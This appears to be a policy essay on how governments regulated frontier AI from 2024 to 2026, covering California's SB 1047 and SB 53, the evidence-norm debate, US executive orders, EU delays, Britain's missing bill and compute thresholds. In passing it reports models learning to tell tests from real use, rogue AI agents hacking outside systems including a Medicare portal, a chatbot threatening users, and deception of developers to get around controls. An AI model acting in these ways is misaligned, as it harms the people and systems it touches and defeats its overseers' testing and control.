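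Democrats wrote, passed, lobbied against and vetoed the bill, so party loyalty explains little here. Newsom was willing to regulate AI, and in the previous month had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, many of them about visible harms such as faked images. Signing those bills and vetoing SB 1047 is consistent with following the evidence norm, but also with wanting to protect the state's largest AI companies, because the 17 bills cost them much less than SB 1047 would have.

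Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In June 2025 the group recommended public disclosure, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. It also judged that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

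On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It applies to developers who train a model using more than 10^26 operations, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the full set of duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. California had legislated on a speculative risk, since no AI system had caused a disaster on that scale.

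Newsom commissioned a report, received it and signed SB 53, which followed much of its advice. If he had used evidence as a pretext, he would probably have found another objection. But the bill had also changed. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's compulsory audit, shutdown requirement and limit on release. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, equal to 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company with full duties. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size. He seems to have accepted an imperfect threshold for requiring paperwork, but not for rules that could stop a product.

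### The dispute over how much evidence is enough

The distinction between substantive and process regulation is central to Casper and colleagues' case against a strict evidence norm. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with a system, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing understanding.

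A break-even calculation shows why the two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the net harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the rule if it is not. Acting now is better than waiting when

*p > C / (C + D)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a limit on releasing models would prevent harm worth 100 if the danger is real and waste 50 if it is not. A government should then be at least 33 percent confident that the danger is real before imposing the limit. If a reporting duty would prevent harm worth only 10 but waste only 0.5, the required confidence is about 5 percent. It would be lower still if the calculation counted what officials learn from the reports.

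Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so waiting for more of it does not reliably lead to the truth. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, in case the documents are used in court. Harms that are easy to measure get studied more than others, and technology companies fund much of the research.

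They propose 15 goals, including a government institute to study AI risks, a register of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, records of computing power and shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. None of the 15 depends on a particular theory of how AI might cause harm. They compared seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. The European Union fully met nine goals and partly met five. Britain and the United States each fully met one, the research institute, and had nothing else in force.

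So two of the governments that had asked most insistently for evidence were doing little to make companies supply it. An official who sincerely wants more evidence should welcome a rule that produces some and imposes little burden. Britain's approach is partly defensible. Its institute had tested models with the companies' consent, and a law might have made that relationship worse, although relying on consent lets companies decide what outsiders see.

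In one of the articles that Casper and colleagues criticised, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found the article's four proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to act on. They also pointed out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

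In July 2025 the same researchers, with three others, proposed a much more specific programme and disclosed their outside interests. The group included Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of catastrophic risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and legally protect outsiders who probe models in good faith. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for evidence to delay action.

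They also observed that policy fields disagree about what counts as evidence. Health officials usually want trials or observational data, while economic officials accept theory and forecasts. Finance ministry officials would find a three-year projection of AI capabilities unremarkable, and officials who refused to consider one when assessing catastrophic AI risk were applying the standards of medicine.

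The two camps therefore agree about most process rules but differ over emphasis. Bommasani's group wants regulators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools like search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative, so a demand to establish it first can postpone action indefinitely. This disagreement could still determine whether governments restrict the release of models.

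The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led with experts nominated by 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting may leave society exposed. The 2026 edition describes a harder version of this dilemma. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason to act, which reversed the usual burden of proof. Meanwhile, more models had learned to distinguish tests from real use, which made reassuring test results less reliable.

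One solution is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Under an "if-then" rule, a government states which test result would trigger which duty, and people who disagree about when that result will come can still support the rule. The rule would also be a fair test of sincerity, because someone who says the evidence is too weak should be able to say what evidence would be strong enough.

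### The repeal of the American order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Republicans had promised this in their July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. When Trump revoked it, nobody had shown that the order's reporting requirements were costly or useless. The Commerce Department had only recently proposed a permanent system of reports on large training runs and computing clusters, and Casper and colleagues thought the repeal might stall it for good.

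This decision fits the strong form of the ideological explanation better than any other in these three years. The instrument existed, companies could comply cheaply, and its purpose was to give the government information it lacked. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

After the repeal, the administration still kept the federal institute that tested models, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its July 2025 action plan, it called for testing frontier models for national security dangers. Congress was less hostile to regulation than the White House. That month the Senate, including almost every Republican, voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

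Trump then tried other ways to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and considered using federal grants as leverage against them, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A shortage of evidence is a weaker explanation for trying to block state rules than for not writing federal ones.

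### The European Union keeps its newest rules and delays its older ones

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. A month earlier, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused. It published a code of practice that developers could use to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta did not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026.

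In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties on systemic risk stayed on schedule.

This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence norm would predict. The Commission postponed the rules covering hiring software, which had already produced documented cases of discrimination, and kept the rules on catastrophic risk from general-purpose models, none of which had caused a catastrophe. The availability of instruments explains the difference fairly well, because the code of practice for general-purpose models was finished and the standards for high-risk systems were not.

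Concern about competitiveness also contributed to the delay. European companies and the American government had been pressing Brussels to lighten its rules, and a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had made weak European growth politically urgent. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European firms, while the systemic-risk rules affected a handful of developers, most of them American. Officials could have preferred to delay the high-risk rules for practical reasons, commercial ones, or both.

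### Britain's missing bill

Britain's inaction is harder to explain by a lack of evidence and instruments. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Parliament had not passed a bill to create them. The government had inherited the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and which has since produced some of the best public evidence on dangerous abilities.

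The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had held the bill back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Britain wanted American investment, and ministers worried that a law would make the country less attractive to AI companies.

A better argument for waiting is that most frontier developers are American, so a British law might reduce the risk only slightly, and that the institute depends on those developers' cooperation. But this argument could also have been made in 2024, when Labour made the promise.

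On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In the statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

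The British government took speculative risks seriously, and loss of control had become Prime Minister Burnham's main reason for acting. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he nevertheless indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. British ministers had also taken the danger seriously in 2021, when they had almost no instruments to use against it. By 2026 they had a tested instrument, but reluctance to act before other countries was holding them back.

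### New evidence and the American response in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for tests. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and cyber-security. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen defences as models like Mythos revealed vulnerabilities. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) treats it as a major change from the hands-off policy of 2025.

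Under the 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, the government is to prepare classified tests of how well models can attack computer networks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The section of the order that sets out this process cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

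The order is narrower than the draft Trump had planned to sign on 21 May. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes. Some people in the industry wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes the draft's rejection to concerns reportedly raised by Trump's adviser David Sacks. Trump's own explanation, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

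Trump did not cite a lack of evidence. Between 21 May and 2 June, the tests stayed the same, but the government's time with each model fell by two-thirds. New evidence seems to have brought the subject back to the president's attention, and beliefs about innovation and rivalry then limited what he would sign. The weak form of the ideological explanation predicts this combination.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation. In practice, the government may have had more power than the executive order gave it. 高 reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later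 that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

If that account is right, officials used laws that predated the debate to stop the release of frontier models. That would weaken the claim that the American government had lacked a legal instrument for restraint, and suggest that it had lacked a reason it found convincing until a model could break into networks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that companies in the voluntary scheme could not really refuse once the White House saw a threat to national security.

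Those methods have drawbacks. Officials finished the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). They showed it only to the companies at a White House meeting. The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the public still could not read it. A secret rule can reduce risk, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and the restrictions on Anthropic.

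More ordinary evidence was also building up. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In June one of the agents had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

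The delay shows why the details of a reporting duty matter. SB 53's 15-day deadline would probably not have applied, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A government that wanted early warnings would have to collect reports of smaller failures.

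On 29 September, the White House responded to the summer's safety failures with a one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it made industry self-regulation the official response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility.

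The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Several of the 15 goals are meant to make companies record and disclose such warnings so that regulators can see them early. Trump also ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). For most of the previous decade, people who used the new term were seen as worriers.

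*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would be much stronger than SB 53 and resembles part of SB 1047, which Newsom refused to sign.

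The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and its negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a separate House proposal, which one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed a weak federal law that cancelled SB 53, developers could have fewer duties than before. Still, fixed ideology would not explain why senior Republicans were discussing a power to block models less than two years after their party's president had repealed a duty to report on them.

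AI companies had also come to disagree about regulation, so officials who deferred to "the industry" had to choose which companies to believe. 高 reports that Anthropic wants compulsory tests and supports a government power to block dangerous models, OpenAI wants one national law, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did it at a median cost of $168. The test had barely detected this danger in spring, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the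 result does not show that they could take over a network that a company was actively defending.

It is too early to know how governments will respond to that result. The record up to then suggests that they act when a danger is demonstrated, and mostly on that specific danger. The June order covers hacking but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, where the evidence is less direct. However, agencies with staff, money and a national security mission were already responsible for cyber-security, so the administration may have acted more because the threat was familiar than because the evidence met a higher standard.

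### Licences for chips

The American government is much more willing to require licences when the target is China. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence to use advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a gap that had let Chinese developers use chips they could not buy by renting them abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

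In June, Trump ruled out turning the voluntary scheme into a licence requirement for American models, and in November officials imposed a licence requirement on foreign use of American chips. Because both sets of officials were dealing with speculative dangers and neither could cite a measured benefit, national rivalry explains the difference much better than evidence does.

The Trump administration has not always put rivalry with China first. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which benefited Nvidia but gave China more computing power. The administration has shifted between commercial and strategic aims in its chip policy, but it has never sought compulsory rules for domestic developers.

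### Whether compute thresholds still work

Compute thresholds were the instrument that made regulation practical in 2023, but they are becoming less effective. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and well above the average rate.

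These are the costs of using a model, but thresholds apply to training it. Cheaper chips, smaller models and lower prices all contribute to the fall in these costs, so the computation needed for training shrinks more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months for language models. The table shows how much training compute would be needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations at the start, with the 13-fold rate as an extreme case.

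| How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every eight months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Falls 13-fold every year | 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At either rate, the model drops below California's threshold almost at once. It drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after a little over two years at the slower rate and about 11 months at the faster one.

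How much this matters depends on the danger. If officials mainly want to watch the most advanced developers, a fixed threshold still works, because those developers' computation keeps growing and will stay above it. New abilities usually appear in their models first. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, it stays just as dangerous when a smaller company reproduces it with a tenth of the computation. The threshold then gives officials a year or two of warning between the first model with the ability and the first one that has it but falls below the threshold.

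Legislators expected some of these problems. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also impose the duties on a model below it. SB 53 counts the computation used to refine a model after its initial training, and a state agency must review the law's definitions every year. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that compute or cost may be the only workable substitute for evaluation until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. When a rule requires only registration, a badly placed threshold means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

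Trump's June order instead selects models by what they can do. This tracks the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, and small, efficient models cannot escape it by using little compute. But a developer cannot know in advance how a model will score on a classified test, as it can with training compute. Because the scheme is voluntary, the government also depends on developers to submit their models, including companies it may never have heard of.

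Lowering the compute threshold every year would keep dangerous abilities covered for longer, but it would bring back the problem of rules that cover thousands of ordinary systems. At the 13-fold rate, a threshold that kept pace would fall in three years to about a seventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Many companies and universities can afford a training run of that size, and most of their models are harmless.
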